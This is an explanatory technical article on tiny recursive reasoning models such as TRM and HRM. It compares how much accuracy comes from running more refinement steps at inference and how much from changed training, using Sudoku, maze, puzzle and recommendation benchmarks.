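# More refinement steps at inference or better training: two ways to raise the accuracy of a fixed-size reasoning model

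## What is being compared, and what stays the same?

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic with its own adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets their values. Extra layers let a network carry out longer chains of computation, but in an ordinary network they also add parameters. A recursive reasoning model instead applies one small stack of layers repeatedly to an internal state, a block of working numbers, before it gives an answer. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) contrasts an ordinary four-layer network, which applies four different functions in order, with four recursive steps, which apply one learned function four times. Whoever runs the recursive model can therefore change the number of repetitions without changing the parameter count.

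Much of the current interest dates from 2025, when Wang, Li and colleagues trained a 27-million-parameter network of this kind on about 1,000 examples (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*). It solved many hard Sudokus and mazes, while the language models they tested solved none. Researchers have since applied the same idea to text in looped language models.

Two methods can make such a model more accurate without making it bigger. One keeps the weights fixed and runs the recursion for longer on each problem. The other changes the training (its data, loss, optimiser, noise or schedule), which produces different weights but the same number of them. Both can raise the score on the same test, so a comparison has to start with which computation the model repeats and what its training rewards.

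### One network, called 21 times

The usual example is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built in *Less is More* as a simplification of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The paper later won first place among the papers in a competition on abstract puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Most of the small puzzle solvers discussed below are variants of TRM.

TRM works with three blocks of numbers. The input x encodes the puzzle, with a list of 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. The answer state y has the same shape and holds the model's current solution; a simple linear readout turns it into a filled-in grid at any moment. The reasoning state z also has the same shape, but no readout ever decodes it, so it serves as scratch space. A single two-layer network, f, updates both states:

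- z ← f(x + y + z), six times in a row
- y ← f(y + z), once

The plus signs mean ordinary addition, number by number. Both lines use the same weights, so only the presence of the puzzle x in the sum determines which job the network does. With x, it updates its scratch space z, and without x, it rewrites the answer y. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried a separate network for each job, which doubled the parameters but lowered accuracy on hard Sudokus from 87.4% to 82.4%. Merging y and z into one state instead lowered it to 71.9%, which she attributes to the model having to store its answer inside its scratch work.

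In each refinement step, TRM runs this cycle of seven calls three times and produces a complete answer. That makes 21 calls to a two-layer network, or 42 layers of computation. The model normally takes 16 refinement steps, so an input passes through 672 layers. If the same model runs for 64 steps, the input passes through 2,688.

| Refinement steps | Calls to the network | Layers of computation | Cost, in normal 16-step runs |
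|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 42 | 1/16 |
| 16 | 336 | 672 | 1 |
| 64 | 1,344 | 2,688 | 4 |
| 512 | 10,752 | 21,504 | 32 |

Each version of TRM has the same number of parameters in every row, about 5 million for the one that mixes information between cells with a fixed pattern of weights and about 7 million for the one that uses attention, as language models do. The last row has a real example in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which ran trained TRMs out to 512 steps without changing any weights.

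These layer counts are nominal. If the internal state stops changing, further steps only reproduce the same answer. Wang and colleagues describe this as the standard weakness of recurrent networks, which tend to settle early, and they designed HRM's two-speed loop to delay it. Also, 672 layers that share weights are less flexible than 672 separate layers.

That lack of flexibility may help when data are scarce. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer network, the same size as HRM, on the same 1,000 Sudokus, and it solved none of the test puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a four-layer TRM scored 79.5%, against 87.4% for the two-layer one, even though she reduced the repetitions to keep total depth about equal. She suspects that bigger networks overfit, memorising the training puzzles instead of learning to solve new ones, but says she has no theory to back this.

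### What training rewards

Ordinary training compares a network's output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through every layer to compute the gradient, which shows how each weight should change. Doing this through 672 layers would mean storing every intermediate state, so memory use would grow with each step.

HRM and TRM avoid backpropagating through the whole sequence of refinement steps by computing a loss at every step. After each step, the training code decodes the current answer, computes the loss, updates the weights and passes y and z to the next step without their gradient history. Each step therefore learns to improve the state it receives, and no error signal flows back to earlier steps. TRM also shortens the backward pass within a step. Only the last of the three cycles carries gradients, so the error travels back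 through seven calls, or 14 layers, while the two earlier cycles only update the state.

The network learns one operation, improving the answer in a given state. TRM's update has no step counter, and nothing in the weights marks step 16 as the last. Running a seventeenth step therefore needs no new code or training. However, the model has not been trained on the states it would reach there, so whether it handles them well has to be tested.

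A second, much smaller output, the halting head, reads the answer state and produces one number, which Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, write as q̂. Training pushes q̂ up when the whole current answer is correct and down when any cell is wrong. The loss at each step is then

loss = CE(predicted grid, true grid) + BCE(q̂, 1 if the whole grid is right, otherwise 0)

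where CE (cross-entropy) penalises wrong cells one by one and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises a wrong verdict on the whole grid.

The head exists to save training time. Once q̂ rises above zero, meaning the model estimates a better than even chance that its answer is right, a new puzzle replaces the current one in the training batch. On hard Sudokus, HRM averaged fewer than two steps per training example, out of a maximum of 16. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained without learned halting, performance on new puzzles dropped sharply, probably because the model spent too long on the same few examples. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) keeps a puzzle in the batch for a random minimum number of steps one time in ten, so that some puzzles still get a long run. The usual training depth of 16 is therefore the maximum number of steps in training, and the typical number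 is far lower.

At test time the usual procedure switches the halting head off and runs all 16 steps on every puzzle. Stopping early would save compute, which doesn't count toward the test score, but would leave a wrong answer uncorrected whenever the head stopped too soon. Some procedures do stop early, such as the one in *Speed is Confidence* (2026), which leaves the loop as soon as q̂ turns positive. In *Resample the Answer*, Illouz (2026) calls one run of 16 steps from the usual starting state the standard pass, which is a convenient unit of compute. The starting values of y and z are fixed random numbers, the same for every puzzle, so repeating a standard pass gives exactly the same answer. Another run can only give a different answer if it uses a different starting state or added noise, an option known as inference width.

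### The test problems

Almost all the evidence on small recursive models comes from a handful of puzzle collections. Nearly all of it uses exact accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every cell is right, so a Sudoku with one wrong digit counts as a failure.

Wang and colleagues assembled **Sudoku-Extreme** from ordinary puzzles and puzzles that enthusiasts consider exceptionally difficult. The standard version has about 423,000 test puzzles but only 1,000 training puzzles, which most groups multiply by shuffling digits and rows in ways that respect the rules. A good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times in a recent collection of handmade puzzles. Illouz tested on 1,000 random puzzles from the test set, while Krishna and colleagues took 1,000 from a players' forum list of the hardest known puzzles, so the accuracies in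 those two papers are for different test puzzles.

**Pencil Puzzle Bench (PPBench).** Waugh (2026) built *Pencil Puzzle Bench* to test language models. It has 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 kinds, including Sudoku, drawn from a Japanese puzzle community. A solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. Sghaier and colleagues adapted the collection for TRM, using six kinds of puzzle on small grids, with about 99,000 training puzzles. They report results on five kinds because TRM already solves every example of the sixth. Their final test set, the "golden" split, has only 49 puzzles, so each one changes the score by about two points.

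In **Maze-Hard**, the model must mark the shortest route through a 30×30 maze, and that route is always longer than 110 cells. There are 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. The answer key lists only one route per maze, even when several are equally short. When Sghaier and colleagues rescored one TRM to accept any shortest route, its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 90.8%, so about seven percentage points of its apparent error were correct routes counted as wrong.

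**ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.** Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists resistance to brute-force search among its design goals. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task in the first set and about 300 in the second. On these tasks, unlike the others, TRM usually solves about 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted copies of each test grid and takes the most common answers, so even its baseline uses on the order of a thousand standard passes per question.

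### Four measurements and three gains

A(w, D) is the exact accuracy, on a stated test set, of a model with weights w that runs for D refinement steps, where D is the inference depth. Training depth, the maximum number of steps during training, has no separate symbol because it is part of the history that produced w. The two depths are easy to confuse, but they can vary independently. For example, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes an HRM trained with up to 16 steps and then tested at 1, 4, 8 and 16.

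Let w0 be the baseline weights and D0 their normal inference depth, usually 16. Let D1 be some larger depth, and let w1 be the weights that come out of a changed training procedure at the same parameter count. Then:

- inference gain = A(w0, D1) − A(w0, D0)
- training gain = A(w1, D0) − A(w0, D0)
- interaction = A(w1, D1) − A(w1, D0) − A(w0, D1) + A(w0, D0)

The gain from extra steps alone, the gain from better training alone, and the interaction between them add up to the whole improvement from the baseline to the new weights at the larger depth. The interaction is the gain the new weights get from extra steps minus the gain the old weights got from them.

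The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration.

| Invented accuracies | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, w0 | 60% | 70% |
| New weights, w1 | 75% | 90% |

More steps at inference raise accuracy by 10 points, and better training raises it by 15. Doing both raises it by 30, which is 5 points more than the sum of the separate gains. This interaction is positive because the new training has also taught the model to make better use of extra steps. If the bottom right cell held 78% instead, the combined gain would be 18 points and the interaction minus 7. We would expect that if the two routes mostly fix the same puzzles, with the newly trained model reaching by step 16 the answers that the old weights reached by step 64.

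The interaction can also be negative simply because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In another invented example, a baseline scores 85%, extra steps raise it to 97%, and new training raises it to 98%. Adding the separate gains of 12 and 13 points to the baseline would give 110%, so the interaction must be minus 10 points or lower. Several of the Sudoku results are close enough to 100% for this to matter. One remedy is to measure the share of baseline failures that a method repairs, as Illouz does. In this example, extra steps repair 80% of them and new training repairs 87%.

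Experiments often fill only two or three of the four cells. A paper that tests a new training method only at 16 steps measures a training gain but not the interaction. A paper that compares its new model at 64 steps with an old model at 16 measures the sum of all three terms, and the reader cannot separate them.

### What "fixed size" leaves free

Fixed size, in this comparison, means a fixed number of parameters. Several other quantities can vary a great deal under that heading.

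The two approaches can differ in training compute. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on Sudoku-Extreme in under 36 hours on a single graphics processor, and on the ARC tasks in about three days on four processors of a more powerful type. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that the ARC run far exceeded the compute the 2025 competition allowed its entrants. A training change may need more or less compute than this, but the developer uses it only once. Extra refinement steps need no additional compute in advance but add some to every answer. Comparing accuracy at equal model size therefore doesn't show which approach uses less compute in total, because that depends on how many answers people want.

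The size of the internal state can also change while the parameter count stays almost the same. For a Sudoku, TRM's state has two blocks of 97 positions (81 cells and 16 spare ones) with 512 numbers each, or 99,328 numbers in all. For a 30×30 maze, the attention version's state grows to about 938,000 numbers with hardly any change in parameters. The state can also grow on the same puzzle. According to Illouz, the experiments in *Speed is Confidence* trained TRMs with four reasoning states side by side and one shared answer state. Such a model has more working memory and does more arithmetic per step, but has almost the same number of parameters.

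The version of TRM without attention has 5 million parameters on Sudoku and 19 million on mazes, because its cell-mixing weights grow with the grid. Model size can also differ in comparisons between papers. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares its final model, which has 13.6 million parameters, with a 7-million-parameter TRM, so the difference in accuracy includes any effect of the difference in size. The paper's gradient experiments give a cleaner comparison because they keep the data, random seed, optimiser, architecture and forward computation identical and vary only how far back through the recursion the error signal travels.

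Glass and colleagues' model is a borderline case. It matches TRM in parameters (5.03 million), network calls per step and calls that carry gradients, but it replaces the two states with one state whose channels update at different speeds. This changes the recursion as well as the training, but it is closer to the training route than to longer inference because it produces new weights with the same model size and the same computation per answer.

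On the ARC tasks, the headline figure of 7 million parameters leaves out a much larger table of learned vectors that stand for the tasks' rules. When the model answers, it receives the test grid and an identifier for looking up a vector in this table, without the task's example pairs. Jolicoeur-Martineau's recipe uses one vector of 512 numbers for each of about 960 tasks in each of about 1,000 altered versions. The table can therefore hold as many as 490 million numbers, about 70 times the size of the network. Extra steps at inference leave the table unchanged, while changing the training means learning it again along with the network.

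## How much accuracy does a trained model gain by running for more steps?

Krishna and colleagues measured the effect of inference depth alone on three trained copies of TRM that other people had posted online. Two of them, labelled Attention-A and Attention-B, use attention and come from separate training runs. The third, labelled MLP, does not use attention. All three had a training depth of 16. Krishna and colleagues ran each one to step 512 on the same 1,000 very hard Sudokus.

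Attention-A solved 59.2% of the puzzles by step 16 and 87.5% by step 512. MLP went from 74.4% to 91.9%, and Attention-B from 52.1% to 72.6%.

### Unfinished runs and failed runs

A model that gives a wrong answer at step 16 may be unable to solve the puzzle, or it may need more steps. Attention-A had 408 wrong answers at step 16 and solved 283 of those puzzles (69%) with more steps. MLP solved 175 of its 256 (68%), but Attention-B solved only 206 of its 479 (43%). Attention-B has the same architecture as Attention-A, so the share of failures that more steps can fix depends on the training run as well as the architecture.

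Of the puzzles Attention-A solved after the normal 16 steps, half were solved by step 62 and a quarter after step 130. For MLP, the midpoint was step 43. Running Attention-A for 64 steps, four times the normal number, would give about half of the gain from running it for 512. Puzzles solved within the normal 16 steps are usually solved well before the limit, and MLP's median for these was step 3.

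The puzzles that Attention-A never solved were typically rated easier than the ones it solved. The dataset rates a puzzle by how often a conventional solver has to backtrack, and the median rating was 27 for puzzles solved within 16 steps, 24 for those solved later and 20 for those never solved. Puzzles are therefore hard for the model for different reasons than they are for a search program.

Step 512 is an arbitrary place to stop, and Attention-A might solve some of its 125 remaining puzzles if it ran to step 2,000. Krishna and colleagues therefore call the unsolved runs persistent and do not claim that they would never finish.

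### What happens inside the model when a run finishes

Krishna and colleagues also measured movement, which is how much an internal state changes in one refinement step as a fraction of its size. They measured it separately for the answer state y and the reasoning state z.

At step 16, the reasoning state of Attention-A runs that had already solved their puzzle changed by a median of 2.5% per step. The change was 76% in runs that solved their puzzle later and about as large in runs that never did. The size of the change therefore separates solved runs from unsolved ones, but it doesn't help predict which unsolved runs will succeed.

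The answer state, y, changes sharply at the step that produces the solution. In Attention-A's late-solving runs, y changed by a median of 24% in the step before the solution and 88% in the solving step. The solving step was the largest change to y so far in 99.3% of these runs. Many earlier steps also rewrote digits in the grid but changed y much less, so the jump is not just a side effect of new output. Right after the solution, the change per step fell by more than a factor of ten and stayed low. The reasoning state showed the jump less reliably, with the solving step its largest change so far in 35% of Attention-A's late-solving runs and 74% of MLP's. Unsolved runs kept changing until the end.

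A run that stops moving could be stable in two senses. Every state near the solution might drift back towards it, or the run might settle along its own path while a sideways push could still throw it off. To find out which, Krishna and colleagues calculated what one more refinement step does to a tiny displacement of the state. A gain below 1 means that the displacement shrinks, and a gain above 1 means that it grows. They did this for 150 puzzles at five different steps each. The medians for Attention-A were:

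| Runs | Gain along the run's own path, step 16 | Gain along the run's own path, step 512 | Largest gain in any direction, step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Solved later | 2.28 | 0.31 | 27 |
| Never solved | 3.44 | 2.09 | 317 |

Along the path of a solved run, the gain is 0.25, meaning each movement is about a quarter as long as the previous one. In the most sensitive direction, however, a single step enlarges a displacement 27 times even in a solved state, and this factor was above 1 at all 750 states.

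To test whether that sensitivity ruins solved answers, the team pushed solved states in exactly that direction, by one ten-thousandth of the state's size, and let the recursion continue. In Attention-A the push grew about 28-fold in one step, then faded to about a tenth of its original size within 16 steps. The growth does not compound because each step turns the enlarged push into a new direction, and the next step enlarges a different one. In MLP the push grew less, about 6.6-fold, but after 16 steps it was still 1.9 times its original size, though the uncertainty range includes fading. MLP nevertheless never lost a solution once it had found one.

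Unfinished runs are far more sensitive to noise. In these runs, a tiny change to the state in any direction, even a random one, grew within 16 steps to roughly the size of the state itself.

### Solved at some step, or correct at the last step

The 87.5% for Attention-A is a cumulative count, in which a puzzle counts as solved if the model had the right grid at any step up to 512. A stricter count, which uses only the grid at the final step, gives nearly the same result on these Sudokus. By step 32, Attention-A had solved 660 puzzles at some point, and 659 of them were right at that step. Of the 875 puzzles it ever solved, 859 stayed right once solved, and the other 16 became wrong but were right again by step 512. Attention-B solved 727 puzzles at some point and had 726 right at the end.

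The results were different for mazes. Krishna and colleagues ran another TRM for the normal 16 steps on the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes. About 800 answers matched the key by step 3. Over the whole run, 806 matched at least once, but only 788 matched at step 16, because the model drew the right route in 18 mazes and then changed it.

Each count can mislead. The cumulative count assumes that someone can recognise the right answer when it appears. A few lines of code can do this for Sudoku, since each puzzle has only one solution and any grid that obeys the rules must be correct. ARC tasks offer no such check on the test grid, so a cumulative score there would overstate the accuracy a user gets. The cumulative count also cannot fall as steps are added, so a model that reached the right answer by chance among many wrong ones would still appear to benefit from more steps. The last-step count hides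 puzzles that the model solved and then lost, and it can make extra steps look harmful when the problem is knowing when to stop.

Both counts treat an almost-right grid as a complete failure, which matters a good deal for Attention-B. Krishna and colleagues took its output at step 16, kept the four highest-scoring digits for each blank cell, and ran an ordinary backtracking search for a grid that obeys the rules. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 75.4%, slightly more than the same weights reached after 512 steps. With two or three candidates per cell, the search added almost nothing, and the team chose four after looking at the same 1,000 puzzles. A search over all nine digits solves every puzzle without the network, so it is hard to say how much of the 22-point gain comes from the model. Still, when a problem has checkable rules, a search that takes little compute can raise accuracy about as much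 as running the model for 32 times as many steps.

### How quickly the returns shrink

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) averages Sudoku-Extreme results over three training runs of each model with different random seeds, whereas Krishna and colleagues tested one copy of each model. Its TRMs scored 79.3% at 8 steps, 83.6% at 16, 86.6% at 32, 90.4% at 128 and 92.1% at 320. Doubling the steps from 8 to 16 added 4.3 points, the next doubling added 3.0, and each later doubling added two points or less on average. The paper's compute figures imply that TRM needs about 22 steps to reach 85%, 53 to reach 88% and 109 to reach 90%.

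These steps also have to run one after another, so adding processors won't shorten the run much. On the team's hardware, 320 steps took 2.8 seconds per puzzle, which is acceptable for a single Sudoku.

The same experiment included HRM and a looped transformer, which repeats one block and receives a loss only at the end of the run instead of after every step. From 16 to 320 steps, HRM rose from 56.8% to 65.4% and the looped transformer from 61.7% to 66.1%. HRM gained as many percentage points as TRM, but TRM had far fewer failures left, and the extra steps corrected about half of them, compared with a fifth of HRM's and a ninth of the looped transformer's. Even with twenty times the compute, HRM remained well below TRM's 8-step score, so the choice of model mattered more here than the number of steps.

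Glass and colleagues ran a similar sweep on their single-state variant of TRM, using the full test set. The model scored 85.1% at 8 steps, 91.2% at 16, 94.8% at 32 and 96.7% at 64. Each doubling removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors, whereas in Baek and colleagues' TRMs a doubling removed a fifth at first and less later on. The two teams trained their models differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that how much an extra step helps depends partly on how the model was trained.

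### Problems other than Sudoku

Sudoku may benefit unusually from extra steps. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tried extra steps on several kinds of problem and found the largest gains on Sudoku and an arithmetic puzzle, with little gain on mazes, ARC or Conway's Game of Life. The maze result fits what Krishna and colleagues saw. Of the 212 mazes that their model got wrong by the answer key, 75 had an equally short route, 116 had a valid route that was on average two cells too long, and only 21 had a broken route. Nearly all the runs had also stopped changing long before step 16, which left little for further steps to complete, though nobody ran that model past step 16.

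Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Compute Time Scaling with Recursive Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted TRM to two problems where the aim is a good solution rather than the single right one. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. In the maximum independent set problem, it is to find the largest set of points in a network such that no two are directly linked. A program can score any proposed solution to either problem. For the tours, Zhang and Swoboda score the answer after every step and keep the best one. The cumulative count is legitimate in this case because choosing the best tour doesn't require an answer key.

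Running the model for more steps did little to improve the independent sets it found. The method fixes a few of the points the model is most confident about, removes them and their neighbours from the network, and starts a fresh run on what remains. When it fixed eight points per round, the results for 16 and 32 steps were indistinguishable. When it fixed two, 32 steps were slightly better. Neither step count exceeds the 32 used in training. Beyond 32 steps, adding parallel runs was a better use of time than adding steps. On average, 200 runs of 32 steps found sets of 45.04 points, while 100 runs of 64 steps found sets of 44.93 in about the same time.

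With one set of weights, answering in a single run gave sets 9.1% smaller than a standard solver's, while answering in rounds, with two points fixed in each, cut the gap to 2.7%. The second procedure takes about 22 rounds of 32 steps, or roughly 700 steps in a row. Long sequential computation therefore improved the results on this task when each new run received a smaller problem, but letting one run continue on the same problem helped very little.

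Recommendation models plateau even earlier. *RecRec* (Deng, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) added a small recursive block to a model that predicts which item a user will choose next, and trained it with nine steps. The score depends on how high the chosen item ranks in the model's top 20, with 1 for first place and 0 if it is missing. On a dataset of software purchases, the score was 0.0966 with no steps, about 0.103 after one and 0.1058 after nine. On a dataset of computer games, it was 0.0496, about 0.058 and 0.0621. On both datasets, one step gave roughly two-thirds of the gain from nine.

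Past step 9, the score rose slightly on three of the four datasets, from 0.1058 to 0.1062 at best on the software data. On the fourth, which records clicks on short videos, it levelled off around step 4 and then declined. Deng and colleagues chose each peak from the same sweep they report, so even these small gains are somewhat overstated. The scores probably plateau early because a person's next purchase depends partly on information missing from their history. More computation cannot supply that information, whereas a Sudoku grid contains everything needed to solve it.

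In each row of the table, the weights stay the same and only the number of steps changes. The last column gives the share of failures at the lower step count that the higher step count fixed.

| Model and problem | Steps | Score | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-A, very hard Sudokus (Krishna and colleagues) | 16 → 512 | 59.2% → 87.5% | 69% |
| MLP, same Sudokus | 16 → 512 | 74.4% → 91.9% | 68% |
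| Attention-B, same Sudokus | 16 → 512 | 52.1% → 72.6% | 43% |
| TRM, Sudoku-Extreme (Baek and colleagues) | 16 → 320 | 83.6% → 92.1% | 52% |
| HRM, Sudoku-Extreme | 16 → 320 | 56.8% → 65.4% | 20% |
| Looped transformer, Sudoku-Extreme | 16 → 320 | 61.7% → 66.1% | 11% |
| Single-state variant of TRM, Sudoku-Extreme (Glass and colleagues) | 16 → 64 | 91.2% → 96.7% | 63% |
| TRM, Maze-Hard, last-step count (Krishna and colleagues) | 3 → 16 | about 80% → 78.8% | none |
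| Independent sets (Zhang and Swoboda) | 16 → 32 | no change to a small gain | – |
| Recommendation, software (Deng and colleagues) | 9 → 15 | 0.1058 → 0.1062 | – |
| Recommendation, short videos | 4 → 16 | slight decline | – |

### Why published TRM scores disagree

Reported accuracies for TRM on Sudoku at 16 steps range from 52% to 88%, all from careful work. Several differences cause the spread.

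Reported accuracies vary partly because the puzzles differ. The lowest figures come from Krishna and colleagues' very hard Sudokus and the highest from the full Sudoku-Extreme test set. The model variant also matters, since MLP scored 15 points higher than Attention-A on identical puzzles at step 16. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Attention-A and Attention-B have the same architecture, but their accuracies differ by 7 points at step 16 and by 15 at step 512. Jolicoeur-Martineau's published 87.4% comes from a single run, while three runs by Baek and colleagues with the official code averaged 83.6%.

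Measured accuracy also depends on when the weights are saved. Glass and colleagues trained TRM twice with a slightly modified recipe and tested it during training. Its average accuracy peaked at 88.3% but fell to 77.3% by the end of training, with one run at 84.6% and the other at 70.0%, even though accuracy on the training puzzles was still rising. They used some of the test puzzles to choose the best point, which slightly inflates the 88.3% figure. Numerical differences can also change a score. Krishna and colleagues evaluated the same Attention-B weights twice and got 531 puzzles right at step 16 the first time. They got 521 the second time, after they had fixed the choice of a numerical routine that otherwise varies with the hardware. By contrast, choosing between the cumulative and the last-step count makes almost no difference on Sudoku.

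In Glass and colleagues' experiment, the best weights scored 11 points higher than the final weights. This is more than the 8.5 points that Baek and colleagues' TRMs gained from running 20 times as many steps. A gain from extra steps is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same saved weights.

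## Why do some runs never reach the answer, and do fresh starts help?

Attention-B had 479 wrong answers at step 16, and 273 of those puzzles were still unsolved at step 512. Rerunning it unchanged would repeat the same failures, so a new attempt has to differ in some way. Researchers have tried changing the starting state, adding noise during the run, rewriting the puzzle in an equivalent form and using slightly different weights.

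### What a stuck run looks like

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. Each refinement step moves the point. If F is one refinement step on puzzle x, a fixed point is a state s for which F(s, x) = s, so further steps change nothing. A model that has solved a puzzle should be at a fixed point that decodes to the solution. A spurious fixed point also satisfies this equation but decodes to a wrong answer. If it attracts nearby states, a run that comes close to it will end up there.

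Sghaier and colleagues use a broader term, bad basin, for a region of the state space that decodes to wrong answers and that the recursion does not leave. A run can keep moving inside a bad basin. This fits TRM better than a fixed point does, because the runs that Krishna and colleagues never saw succeed were still changing at step 512.

Whether a run reaches the answer seems to depend a lot on its starting state. Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, found that TRM's Sudoku runs separate within the first few steps and then settle into states that depend on where they started. Failed runs levelled off at a high error and stopped exploring. On PPBench, Sghaier and colleagues found that runs that succeeded late first stayed in one region with a negative halting score, as failed runs do, then jumped to another region and solved the puzzle. Nothing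 in the early steps showed which runs would jump.

### Ren and Liu's study of HRM

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked HRM's internal state as it worked on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and found four kinds of run. Some reached the solution within a few steps. Others hovered around one point for many steps, then jumped and solved the puzzle almost at once. Failed runs either wandered with a high error or converged on a spurious fixed point.

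On a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly to a plateau, stays there, and then falls to zero in one step. The average error over the test set falls smoothly because these sudden drops happen at different steps for different puzzles.

For one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped the area around two attractors, one right and one wrong. Runs that started nearer the right one solved the puzzle in one or two steps, while those nearer the wrong one stayed there for a long time or permanently. Ren and Liu also counted the repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes of the decoded grids. On the way from the wrong attractor to the right one, this count rises slightly before it drops to zero, so a small move in the right direction makes the grid look worse. They do not claim that HRM actually minimises such a count.

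They conclude that HRM is "guessing" and not reasoning. The sudden jumps support part of that, but the earlier steps may still have been useful even where the error curve is flat, since the state can change without changing the decoded grid.

HRM also failed on some Sudokus with a single blank cell. On nearly finished grids like these, it kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training, in which every puzzle was very hard and the loss at each step trained only that step, so HRM had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone.

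They tried three remedies, which fall on different sides of the comparison between training and inference:

- **Data mixing** changes the training. For every training puzzle, they added an easier copy with some of the blanks already filled in.
- **Relabelling** changes only inference. They swapped the digits of a test puzzle, for example turning every 1 into a 7, ran HRM on nine such versions and translated the answers back. HRM has a separate learned vector for each digit, so an equivalent puzzle sends it down a different path.
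- **Model bootstrapping** leaves the training recipe alone but uses more of its output. Ren and Liu kept ten sets of weights from the later half of one training run and ran them all.

The last two produce several answers per puzzle. Ren and Liu discarded the runs in which the halting mechanism never signalled a stop and took a majority vote among the rest.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
|---|---|
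| HRM | 55.0% |
| + data mixing | 59.9% |
| + bootstrapping | 64.2% |
| + relabelling | 73.2% |
| + data mixing and relabelling | 78.4% |
| + data mixing and bootstrapping | 79.3% |
| + bootstrapping and relabelling | 85.4% |
| + all three | 96.9% |

The training change, data mixing, added 4.9 points alone, and the two multi-attempt methods, relabelling and bootstrapping, together added 30.4. All three added 41.9, which is 6.6 points more than the sum of those gains. The extra points seem to come from the additional sets of weights used in bootstrapping. Data mixing with bootstrapping gained ten points more than the sum of their separate gains, while data mixing with relabelling gained almost exactly the sum.

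The 96.9% came from ten sets of HRM's weights, which total 270 million parameters instead of 27 million, so it is not a result at constant size. The 73.2% from relabelling is a fairer measure of what extra inference did for one unchanged model, and it took about ten runs per puzzle.

On Maze-Hard the pattern reversed. Bootstrapping raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%, while relabelling (here, swapping the start and end of the maze) raised it only to 76.7%. Ren and Liu found few spurious fixed points in the mazes. Most failures came from runs that didn't keep a correct route.

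### Adding noise and keeping the best attempt

Sghaier and colleagues built the Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model (PTRM) to get different attempts out of one trained TRM. It needs no retraining and no knowledge of the puzzle's rules. For each puzzle, it does the following:

1. Make K copies of the usual starting state.
2. Before every refinement step, add random Gaussian noise to the reasoning state z of each copy. A setting σ controls the size of the noise.
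3. Run every copy for D steps.
4. Read the halting head's output q̂ for each copy and return the grid with the highest value.

This costs K × D/16 standard passes. K is the inference width and D the inference depth.

The standard pass failed on one PPBench puzzle, but 8 of 100 noisy attempts solved it, while the other 92 stayed in the same bad basin. If the true escape rate is 8%, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.92^K, which is 34% for 5 attempts, 88% for 25 and more than 99.9% for 100. With an escape rate of one in a thousand, 100 attempts would still fail nine times out of ten, so extra width also has diminishing returns.

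The right answer often appears in only a small minority of attempts, so the method of choosing among them matters as much as the noise. On PPBench, q̂ ended near +6 on correct runs and near −6 on wrong ones, or estimated probabilities of about 99.8% and 0.2%. With 100 attempts at each of 313 validation puzzles, choosing by q̂ gave 94.6% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for taking the most common answer.

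Noise early in the run produced most of the gain. With 25 attempts, accuracy on the validation puzzles was 91.8% with noise at every step, 89.6% with noise only at the start, and 85.6% with noise only in the second half of the run. Sampling digits from the model's final output probabilities, as language models do with words, raised the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer only from 81.2% to 81.5%, compared with 96.0% for noise in z. Sghaier and colleagues also tried steering the attempts towards states with a higher q̂, but this gave no improvement over noise alone.

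They then compared many short attempts with one long run at the same compute. On the 49 golden puzzles of PPBench, TRM scored 62.6% with 16 steps and 69.4% with 1,600. PTRM scored 89.8% with 100 attempts of 16 steps, solving ten more puzzles than the long run. The gap was smaller on the 313 validation puzzles, where TRM scored 81.2% with 16 steps and 83.4% with 1,600, and PTRM scored 94.6% with 100 attempts. On tapa, a shading puzzle, the long run lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 42.3%.

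Width also saves time when there are few puzzles, because the attempts can run in parallel. On one graphics processor, 1,600 steps in a row took 8 seconds per puzzle, while 100 parallel attempts took 0.18 seconds. When there are enough puzzles to keep the processor full, both methods process the same number per second.

On Sudoku-Extreme, 100 attempts of 64 steps each raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%. This takes as much compute as 400 standard passes for every puzzle, including the 87% that the first pass had already solved.

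### Retrying only the rejected puzzles

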